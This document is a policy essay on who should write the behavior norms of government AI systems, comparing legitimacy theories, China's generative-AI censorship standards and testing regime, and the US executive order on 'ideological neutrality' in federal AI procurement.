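# Who Should Author the Behavior Norms of a State's AI

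## What a government AI's behavior norms are and how to judge who sets them

The behavior norms of an AI system are the rules and values that determine what it says, does, prioritizes and refuses. Public bodies already use such systems. California opened an AI assistant called Poppy to state employees in September 2025. A month later the North Dakota Legislative Council began using AI to help summarize bills, and in March 2026 the Los Angeles Superior Court took on an AI company to help with research, drafting and case management. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, expect more sensitive uses to follow in policing, dispute resolution and the military. They say that a few engineers at a handful of companies shape how these models tend to respond, through an informal and changing process. The question of authorship is whether those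 engineers should have that job and, if not, who should. A norm's author is the person or body that decides its content, even if someone else later builds or enforces it.

An applicant might ask a public benefits office's AI assistant, built on a commercial language model, whether she must report the income of a brother who has been sleeping on her sofa. The assistant could quote the regulation, explain when a relative does not count as part of the household, advise her to report the income to be safe, or send her to a caseworker. Advising applicants to report such income to be safe protects the agency's budget but will cost some of them money they have a right to. So somebody has to decide whose interest comes first when the rule is unclear.

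An official at the same office asks for a list of likely fraudsters. To produce one, the assistant needs norms for which facts it may use (missed appointments, postcode, nationality) and how strong a suspicion must be before it lists someone. It would also need a norm to decline.

Then a voter asks whether the benefits policy is fair. The assistant might set out the arguments on each side, repeat the government's reasons, give a verdict or decline. More knowledge does not pick between these. As John P. Nelson observes in Issues in Science and Technology's *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), everyone supports fairness in the abstract and people disagree vehemently about what is fair in practice. (Whether a state may let its assistant take a side at all is the old problem of state neutrality.)

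The answers also vary by vendor. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) reports a test of four leading language models on versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death would save five others. All four models were more willing than human participants to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley. Anthropic's Claude was very hesitant to push a man off a bridge or sacrifice one patient for five, while the other three were willing. A benefits office that changes vendors may therefore change the moral judgments its AI makes, even if no one in government decided to change them.

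### Where a norm enters the system

A norm can reach the assistant at five points, and different people control them.

| Point of entry | At the benefits office | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training toward a model specification, the developer's document on how its models should behave | General habits, such as how frank the answers are and which requests the model refuses | The developer |
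| Standing instructions, which the model receives ahead of every conversation | "Refer unclear household cases to a caseworker" | The agency or its contractor |
| Filters, separate software that checks questions and answers | A block on any output that lists named people as suspects | The developer, the agency or both |
| Contract terms | The vendor's usage policy limits what officials may do; the purchase terms limit what the vendor may supply | Both sides, according to their bargaining power |
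| Law | A ban on using nationality to select people for investigation | Legislature, executive and courts |

These layers can conflict, so AI companies rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command with a small set of hard rules that neither customers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that apply unless someone asks for something else. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays the company's summary, in which OpenAI writes the specification and trains models to respect its boundaries, "developers" direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. A benefits agency that builds its assistant on OpenAI's model counts as a "developer". It can change the defaults but not the hard rules, and if it gives no instruction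 about brothers who sleep on the sofa, OpenAI's default applies.

Law formally outranks all of this, but it binds people and organizations. A new statute on household income may not change the assistant's answers until somebody edits the instructions, adds a filter, renegotiates the contract or gives the assistant the new text. If nobody does, the agency can be in breach of the law for months.

### Writing a norm and carrying it out

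Suppose a parliament forbids the use of nationality in fraud lists. Parliament is the norm's author because it chose the content. A contractor builds the norm in by removing the data field and instructing the model not to infer nationality from names. An audit office supervises, perhaps by sampling lists. A court enforces the norm by annulling an investigation that began from a list that used nationality. These other bodies have real power, but they are not authors, and neither is an official who reviews every list before it goes out.

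Building the norms into a model is a separate job from writing them, partly because it can fail. OpenAI calls its specification an interface rather than an implementation, and says that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Training can lag behind a revision or teach behavior that contradicts the text. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere. A bad answer from the benefits assistant may therefore come from a bad norm or from training that failed to instill a good one.

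Author and builder are also harder to tell apart when the norm is vague. If parliament had written only "treat applicants fairly", the contractor would have had to decide whether nationality may count, and so would have authored the part that matters. The same can happen inside a developer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) asks models to exercise judgment in situations their instructions do not address. That may well produce better answers than a long rulebook, but it leaves more of the norms' content to training, where outsiders have the hardest time seeing it.

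### The candidate authors

Seven bodies could plausibly write the norms of a state's AI. A legislature can put them in a statute, which connects them most clearly to the voters. Engel explains that German constitutional law requires an explicit statutory delegation for any interference with freedom or property. The executive, meaning a president, prime minister or minister, can quickly order its own offices to use only assistants that meet certain conditions. An agency can publish draft norms, take public comments, answer the significant ones and issue a final version. The legislature can also delegate the work to an independent commission whose members politicians cannot freely direct or dismiss.

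Courts write norms more narrowly, case by case and mostly as limits, and only after somebody has sued. Citizens could write them through randomly selected panels, surveys or public charters. The last candidate is the private developer, whose specification settles whatever the other six do not. With government AI, private norm-setting is the default, whereas German law, by Engel's account, allows private bodies to exercise public power as an exception that needs an explicit justification, such as superior expertise.

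### Three kinds of legitimacy

Comparing these authors requires some idea of what makes a decision legitimate, meaning acceptable to the people who live under it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1999) distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the governed having a say in the decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that work well for them. Scholars used output legitimacy to defend the European Union, whose institutions answer to voters only indirectly but had achievements such as the common market. Vivien Schmidt (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which comes from an open, reasoned, accountable and inclusive process between the input and the output.

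At the benefits office, input legitimacy depends on whether applicants and taxpayers, or people they elected, had any influence on the household-income norm. Output legitimacy depends on whether the right people get the right payment without long delays. For throughput legitimacy, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a usable checklist: reason-giving, participation and review, in forms that suit automated decisions. It ranks these alongside accuracy and efficiency. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) uses the slightly different categories of outcome, procedure and structure, where structure covers who sets a system's objectives. Its example is a hiring system that recommends every group at equal rates, which does not fix the fact that applicants have no way to correct an error and disabled people are shut out of the system's development.

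An obvious objection to adding up an author's marks is that the three kinds can conflict, and then the total tells us little. A developer with good engineers might write a norm that works well but that nobody voted for, while a long public consultation might delay a correction applicants badly need. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found something like this conflict in public attitudes. They showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, with either humans or AI doing the work. Describing AI's practical benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the feeling of having lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. When the text added that the state might become dependent on the AI, or that citizens could not see how it made decisions or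 effectively challenge them, trust fell below the level for human administration and the feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4.

Another concern is that people who demand a say may mostly want to get their way. Engel and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money through a tedious task and owed a 30% tax, which went to organizations on a list of ten. They could pay for influence over which organization received it. The more influence they were offered, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most of them expected, correctly, that other people would choose recipients they liked too, and Engel concludes that they were using their say to get the outcome they wanted. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, reports some contrary evidence from a randomized experiment with 181 people. Every participant met a decision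 that went against their stated preference, but those who had explored a display of other people's experiences with the issue judged the decision more legitimate. The sample is small, but process seems to matter somewhat even to people who lost.

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, made an early attempt to measure all three kinds for AI in public decisions. In April 2019 they randomly assigned 572 members of a German online panel to read one of three accounts of how the EU sets its annual budget. In the first, politicians decided, as they do now. In the second, an AI calculated the allocation and officials only signed it. In the third, an AI made a proposal that politicians debated and could change. The budget was the same in all three accounts.

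The AI acting alone scored lowest on every measure. Compared with politicians alone, the effect size r was 0.25 for input legitimacy and 0.15 for throughput. For output, it was 0.11 for whether the process would reach its goals, where the researchers had expected the AI to do better, and 0.15 for acceptance of the decision. (By the usual convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.) The mixed arrangement scored below the politicians on input, with an r of 0.13, and matched them on the other measures. Every arrangement scored low on input, where even the politicians averaged 1.90 out of 5.

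A newer experiment, *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), found a similar result using the same scheme. It surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about where to put wind turbines. Either an AI or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and a regional authority approved them. The AI version scored slightly lower on input legitimacy (a standardized effect of 0.12), with no detectable difference on throughput or output. Telling people that energy was a matter of national security made no difference. As the researchers point out, planners do not routinely use citizens' councils, so the gap may reflect citizens' visible participation more than any dislike of AI.

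Both experiments have a larger limitation on the question of authorship, because they varied who made the decision but didn't specify who had told the AI what a good decision was. Starke and Lünich say that their texts did not mention the criteria for an "optimal" budget, and those criteria are the behavior norms. A respondent who disliked the AI budget might have felt differently about an AI following priorities that parliament had voted for, but neither experiment tested this.

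Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) come closer in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, where they asked who should govern AI. In December 2025 they had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between hypothetical schemes of regulation. Respondents preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, but only by about three percentage points, compared with twelve for safety over innovation. The preference for government was clear for policing and warfare but absent for the workplace. It held in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference and Brazilians leaned slightly toward the companies. These results give modest support for taking authorship of the norms away from developers, but they don't show which public body should have it.

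### Capture, continuity and minorities

Surveys also measure only whether people consider an arrangement legitimate. A majority can be content with a bad one, particularly if the harm falls on others or comes after the next election. Three further tests address dangers that average approval can hide.

Partisan capture occurs when those in office use the power to set norms to favor their own side. It would naturally arise in the answer to the voter's question, because every government would like its assistant to call its benefits policy fair. An author resists capture to the extent that the party in power cannot choose the author's members, rewrite the norms or punish the author for an unwelcome answer. Private developers can be captured too, because a company that sells to the government has reasons to please it.

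Continuity matters most to the applicant. If the household-income norm flips with each change of government, two women in the same situation, each with a brother staying on her sofa, get different advice, and neither can plan. But Engel counts openness to change, including the chance that the ruling party loses office, among the conditions of democratic legitimacy. Entrenchment, which makes a norm harder to change than its author's ordinary decisions, therefore needs its own justification. A reasonable version of the continuity test is whether changes come through a known procedure, with notice and reasons, and whether the assistant keeps following a definite norm in the meantime.

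Minority protection concerns the people on the official's list, who are few, often poor, and unlikely to swing an election. In a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens that Nelson cites in Issues in Science and Technology, over 80% supported protecting minority interests, which is encouraging, but this is support in the abstract. Following public opinion can even harm the people on the list. Frazier and Reddie warn that on polarized issues a single "public" position is an average that almost no citizen holds, and that a model which tracks public judgment will also reproduce its mistakes. If most people believe that foreigners cheat more, an assistant that follows that belief will put more foreigners on the list. The test is whether someone on the list can get the norm changed without first winning over the majority.

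## China: the party-state writes the values and tests for them

In China the executive, led by the Communist Party, writes behavior norms for commercial AI models, and companies test their models against those norms before launch. The central rule is Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which requires generative AI services to uphold the "core socialist values". The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the Measures jointly with six other government bodies, including the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, and they took effect on August 15, 2023.

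The Party introduced these twelve values as a set in 2012. Four are for the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four for the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness). The list gives engineers little to build from, and a liberal could agree with nearly all of it.

Article 4 is far more specific about what a model may not produce. It bans content that incites subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system, threatens national security or interests, harms the nation's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans violent or obscene content, "false or harmful information", and the promotion of terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred and ethnic discrimination. These prohibitions give the twelve values most of their practical meaning.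 But a company can't tell from a ban on harming the nation's image how its chatbot should answer a question about the famine of 1959 to 1961.

### From a prohibition to a pass mark

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, turned the prohibitions into tests a model can pass or fail in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The version now in force is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025.

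Both versions list 31 risks. Eight come under the heading of content that violates the core socialist values, and they repeat the political and public-order bans in Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other fourteen cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot, and a user will later ask it whether Tibet should be independent. The question falls under separatism, so the company must first limit the amount of separatist writing in its training data. It samples each source, such as a website, and drops the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters what remains. Assessors then read at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% of them must be clean. They also run software over at least a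 tenth of the data, and 98% of that must be clean.

The company also builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. Each of the eight political and public-order risks needs at least 200 keywords, and each kind of discrimination needs at least 100. "Tibetan independence" would presumably be one of the keywords. The keywords help the company find bad training data and are one way to screen what users type.

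Next the company writes the test questions for its own model. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and the company updates it monthly. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk. Two smaller banks test refusals, one with at least 500 questions the model should refuse and the other with at least 500 it should not. Assessors draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and may refuse at most 5% of the second.

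The second refusal bank must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass the exam by training its model to avoid politics. On many political subjects, the model must answer without harming the national image or undermining unity. The easiest way to do both is to recite the official account. China Media Project (2025) observed that DeepSeek's R1-0528, the company's most tightly controlled model up to that time, consistently answered sensitive questions with stock phrases like those in state media.

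The numbers did not change between the two versions, but their legal standing did.

| Subject | TC260 document, February 2024 | National standard, since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% limit for training sources; 90% pass rate for answers | Requirement | Requirement |
| 95% and 5% refusal rates; 96% and 98% data checks | Requirement | In an appendix "for reference" |
| Keyword library and question banks | In the main text, with some of the sizes only recommended | In the same appendix; question banks must cover every language the service supports |
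| Information that Chinese law blocks | Banned as training data | No separate ban |
| Building on another company's model | Only if that company has filed the model with the regulator | No such clause |
| Users who keep entering forbidden content | Measures such as suspension after three times in a row or five in a day | The company sets the number and announces it |

This looks like a loosening, and a GB/T standard is formally only a recommendation, as the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions explains. In practice the difference may be small. One stated purpose of the standard is to support the filing procedure that services must complete before launch, and the assessment method in its appendix treats a model that misses either refusal rate as non-compliant. But the Georgetown University editors of the English translation think it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter provisions while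 Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

Companies also help write the norms. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business helped draft the national standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry. The company that runs a service also compiles the keywords and writes the questions. The state forbids separatism and sets the pass mark at 95%, while a compliance team at the company decides whether a question about Tibetan-language schools belongs in the bank of questions to refuse. The team therefore has a small part in writing the norms, but its discretion is limited because the regulator can fine the company or shut it down.

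### Public services and government tools

Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate content for the public in mainland China, and exempts companies, research bodies and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Another article requires services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. A guide from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau distinguishes filing a model from registering a service that only calls a model somebody else has filed. By November 2025, CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, counted 611 services and 306 apps that had completed the process.

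So a chatbot that answers citizens on a city's website falls under the Measures, but an assistant that drafts memos inside a ministry does not. Separate guidelines cover the ministry's assistant. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the national planning commission published the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* in October 2025. They apply to government departments at every level and serve as a "basic reference" rather than binding law.

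The guidelines connect to the Measures in two ways. Departments that provide AI services must comply with the Measures, including the duties to file and to assess safety. Departments should also adopt only market-tested models that a developer has already filed for common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents. The second link matters more for internal tools such as the memo assistant. The Measures don't cover the assistant itself, but its underlying model has probably been through the safety assessment, so the ministry gets the norms used in that assessment along with the model.

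Departments have more freedom in more specialized work. To support law enforcement or predict market risks, they may train their own models on expert knowledge and specialized data, and the guidelines do not require them to start from a filed model. They must establish "reasonable mechanisms" for what a model should answer or refuse, but the guidelines set no refusal rates and list no topics. The guidelines also encourage departments to use news media's experience in content review to vet training data. Because the Party supervises China's news media, this gives its propaganda system a role in tools that the public never sees.

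Counties and lower levels of government are normally supposed to use the model of the government above them, so a province's choice spreads widely. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the state think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 large models already in use by provincial and local governments. There may also be a more specific test for such models. In an account carried by Huanqiu, a security vendor says it checked one province's assistant in 2025 against a TC260 safety specification for government models, looking for answers that strayed in content or exceeded the assistant's authority.

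### How the models answer political questions

The most careful comparison so far is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They asked four Chinese models and five foreign ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations at a given setting. The questions came from events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked.

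BaiChuan refused 60% of questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the foreign models, all versions of GPT and Llama, refused more than 2.8%. Pan and Xu also counted answers that completely missed the key facts. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. Some of these answers disputed the question and others left out the point. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

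The state's norms may cause these refusals, or Chinese models may have learned them from Chinese text that censors had already cleaned. Pan and Xu looked for the second effect by asking the same questions in English. Refusals fell, as one would expect if the training text mattered, but the gap between the languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese and foreign models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against a general lack of skill as the explanation. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model from before the Measures, also refused least. But it is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu say their study can't establish cause.

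Other research suggests that the training text has an effect of its own. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, although no Chinese regulator had tested either. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of such bias in every model it covers. Decades of censorship would probably have given Chinese models some of their habits even without Article 4. But the difference in refusals is so large that it is hard to explain unless companies are deliberately complying. The regulator says it made them do so in a campaign from April to July 2025, when it had BaiChuan drop questionable data sources and other companies improve their blocking of politically sensitive content.

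Refusal rates also miss the answers that follow the official line. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, measures these by counting the Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5% of them in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. On a larger set of questions, CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The two sets of scores are not comparable, so they don't show that Chinese models are getting worse.

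CAISI is not neutral either. When NIST, its parent agency, announced the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary called them proof that "American AI dominates". Still, CAISI's findings point in the same direction as those of Pan and Xu, who were not tasked with promoting American AI.

Test results conflict on whether switching languages helps. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The chatbots gave nearly the same refusals and official answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The results may differ because a consumer chatbot has filters around the model, whereas CAISI's low English scores are for the model alone. Pan and Xu also questioned the models directly rather than through consumer apps. When they tried apps by hand, they found that a service could also end and erase a whole conversation,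 so their percentages may understate the censorship an ordinary user in China encounters. They drew up the questions in June 2023, and the newest model in their sample dates from early 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

### The case for letting the state decide

Articles 1 and 3 of the Measures list the aims as national security, the public interest, citizens' lawful rights and the development of AI. A defender of the system would first argue that it protects stability. A popular chatbot talks to millions of people at once, and if it spreads a rumor about a massacre or encourages ethnic violence, a correction may come too late. On this argument, the state should set the limits in advance because it is responsible for public order.

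The standard is public, so anyone can read the 31 risks and the pass marks, whereas a private developer can rewrite its own specification without asking anyone. Other governments could sensibly copy the cap on refusals, because a model that refuses everything is safe for its maker but useless to the public. However, the standard does not require companies to publish their keywords or questions, which decide what users are told and change every week or month. Users also have no right to learn which rule produced a refusal. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and could only guess that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao had triggered the refusal.

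The argument from national self-determination is stronger than Western critics usually allow. If China wrote no norms, its citizens would live with norms written by private developers, including foreign companies they cannot influence. American officials reason similarly. In a statement on DeepSeek, the Commerce Secretary called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and a US order of July 2025 sets ideological conditions for the models that federal agencies buy. But self-determination only supports the claim that people in China should decide, and a further argument is needed to show that the Party may decide for them.

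That step has weak input legitimacy. The Cyberspace Administration adopted the Measures at an office meeting in May 2023, and six other executive bodies approved them. Voters cannot use a competitive election to remove the officials involved. According to Digital Policy Alert, the public could comment on the draft national standard from May 23 to July 22, 2024. But Article 4 had already settled which content was forbidden, and comments on a technical standard could not reopen it.

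Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found a preference for government authority in China, which gives some support to the defense that Chinese people seem content with this arrangement. But the norms limit what people can find out about the government whose authority they are judging. Pan and Xu point out that the least informed users lose the most, because they ask in order to learn and may mistake an evasive answer for a complete one. People who can't easily discuss the Party's record also have trouble asking for different norms, so their consent is weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere.

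Partisan capture is part of this system's design, because the ruling party's government defines what harms the nation's image, and the party's own record is a large part of that image. The system does better on continuity, at least for the categories, which have hardly changed since 2023.

### Uyghur and Tibetan users

On paper, Article 4 protects minorities fairly well. It bans content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, and it also requires developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity and belief when they choose training data and design algorithms. The exam includes at least 50 questions on each of these. A model would fail a question if it advised a landlord not to rent to Uyghurs or treated Tibetans as likely fraudsters.

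The same article bans content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image, and the state decides what counts as each. The anti-discrimination rule therefore protects minorities much better against their neighbors than against officials. It is safe to answer a Uyghur or Tibetan who asks about a landlord's prejudice, but an accurate answer about mass detention in Xinjiang implicates the government, and a compliance team could treat it as harming the nation's image, undermining national unity or spreading false information.

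The evidence on Uyghurs fits this reading. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that researchers asked one of DeepSeek's open models about Uyghur detention camps and it claimed there was no evidence that they existed. A second model, distilled from the first (trained on its output), answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". So the knowledge was available, at least to the second model's developers. But in tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, other developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line.

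Milder questions can get a political answer too. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that when researchers asked Kimi to recommend programs that preserve Uyghur culture, it directed them to an initiative with links to Hong Kong and the mainland. In a CEIAS experiment on minorities and rights in other countries, roughly one in three of Kimi's answers and one in four of DeepSeek's included Chinese official positions.

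There are fewer published measurements for Tibetans, and the comparisons that report their languages used Chinese, English and a few other major languages, not Tibetan or Uyghur. The national standard requires question banks only in the languages that a service supports. Someone who writes in Tibetan may therefore find that a service doesn't support the language, or that no outside researcher has checked its Tibetan answers.

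Neither group has a good way to change the norm. Chinese courts cannot annul a ministerial rule such as the Measures, whereas annulment by a court matters a great deal in the German and Dutch cases. The national standard does require every service to accept complaints and set a deadline for handling them. A Uyghur user could use that channel to ask for a correct answer about the camps, but a company that agreed would risk its filing.

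## The US order on ideological neutrality: the elected executive as author

The US executive has also written a rule about the politics of AI models, but an elected president issued this one, and it applies only to models that federal agencies buy. The White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), which Donald Trump signed on July 23 as Executive Order 14319, requires agency heads to buy only large language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

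Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

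The order names only one dogma, DEI, and defines it broadly in its opening section. The definition covers distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating on either ground, which few people would defend. It also covers the mere "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. As evidence, the order describes one image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and another that would not celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. It also describes a model that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

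The exception for judgments that a user prompts is easy to apply. If a federal speechwriter asks for the best case for affirmative action, the model may write it. The exception for judgments a user can readily see is stranger. The order lets vendors satisfy it by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specification or test results. A developer could therefore publish a specification that treats systemic racism as an established fact and claim to comply. But an agency could still reject the model, because the ban on favoring dogmas is in a separate sentence that has no such exception.

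### From the order to the contracts

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, 120 days to write guidance, and OMB took 141. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* observed that the memo reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts. Most of the memo concerns what vendors must hand over.

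| When | What the agency asks the vendor for |
|---|---|
| Every purchase | An acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card (a summary of training, risks and test scores); user guides; a way for users to report answers that break the principles |
| When the planned use calls for more | Standing instructions and filters; training steps that affect accuracy; bias tests, such as matched prompts on political topics; training done abroad; changes made to satisfy any other government's rules; changes made by a reseller |
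| To avoid where practicable | Sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model |

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing policies and to give their own staff a way to report violations. They must make compliance a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. If an agency does so after giving the vendor reasonable time to fix the problem, the order requires the vendor to pay the cost of removing its model. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

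The Department of Energy issued its version, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), on May 8, two months after the deadline. Its contract clause bars systems from systematically favoring or disfavoring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, and it names no specific doctrine. Contractors must test for bias and pay to fix whatever the government finds. If they don't, the department can withhold payment or terminate the contract. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, went further in its own clause that fall and mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles".

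The Pentagon took longest to issue guidance. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department's contracting chief sent out three templates on October 20, 2026. The office that needs the tool uses the first to select which disclosures to demand. The second tells bidders what to submit, and the third supplies wording for the contract. Under the covering memo, compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but each part of the military can adapt the language to its own purchases.

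The order allowed exceptions for national security systems, and the budget office exempted them but encouraged agencies to apply the principles anyway. Later directives closed much of that gap. In a January 2026 memo quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that DEI and "social ideology" had no place in the department and that it must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objective answers. The legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* objects that the memo made "model objectivity" a main buying criterion without defining it. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) barred military and intelligence agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias". It also directed them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers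 of up to a year.

The president wrote the two principles, and officials under him decided much of what neutrality means in a contract. The Energy Department's wording sets a different norm from the one Trump signed, and arguably a better one.

### Whether anyone has lost a contract

No agency appears to have refused or ended a contract because a model broke either principle. A refusal would be hard to detect because an agency can give a bid a lower score without announcing why. But the government has had at least one obvious chance to act.

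Elon Musk's company xAI signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply its Grok model to federal agencies for $0.42 per agency. In a letter published by Public Citizen (2025), a coalition argued that Grok was incompatible with the administration's own AI principles. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes some of the evidence, such as Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its expressions of skepticism about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". When a senator asked about antisemitic conspiracy answers from Grok, Kratsios said the procurement restrictions would cover that kind of behavior. According to Hickok, as of March 2026 the administration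 had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use.

Early in 2026, Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government after the company insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This was the nearest thing to a termination, but the dispute did not involve either of the order's principles. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against the government that August.

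### The case for letting the president decide

A government has to tell its suppliers what it wants, and if nobody in office does so for AI, the developer's defaults apply. The president is a natural choice for this role because he won a national election and directs the agencies that use the models, so voters who dislike how a federal benefits assistant behaves know whom to blame. NSPM-11 applies this reasoning to the military, attributing the public's trust in it to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process. Engineers who write model specifications at AI companies are not part of that chain.

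The principles themselves also have defenders outside the administration. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), called them reasonable, "if imperfectly articulated". Most people would surely prefer a truthful and nonpartisan assistant to an untruthful or partisan one. A supporter writing in City Journal argued that "woke" ideas spread through institutions and then degrade them. If models had already absorbed one side's views from their developers, an elected official who pushed back would be correcting a bias that no voter had approved.

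Election gives the president's norms some input legitimacy, though less than it may seem. Voters choose a president for many reasons, so the winner can't infer from the result how they want a chatbot to discuss unconscious bias. Throughput legitimacy is weaker still. A president can sign an order without a public comment period, so outsiders' influence depends on whether officials consult them. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) credits the order's design to two White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, and the City Journal writer describes working with Sacks and others to define the problem. The administration collected more than 10,000 responses before publishing its AI Action Plan, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, but that consultation covered AI policy in general.

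The speed of an executive order is a real but limited advantage. Trump could create the rule by signing it, but the Pentagon's templates arrived almost fifteen months later. A statute might have taken longer to pass, and would then have needed the same guidance and contract language.

### Neutrality defined by one side's doctrine

Critics saw the order as partisan capture from the start. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, in a news report reprinted by Jewish World Review, said that the order is not neutral because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints and no right-leaning ones. Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", which is consistent with Jain's criticism.

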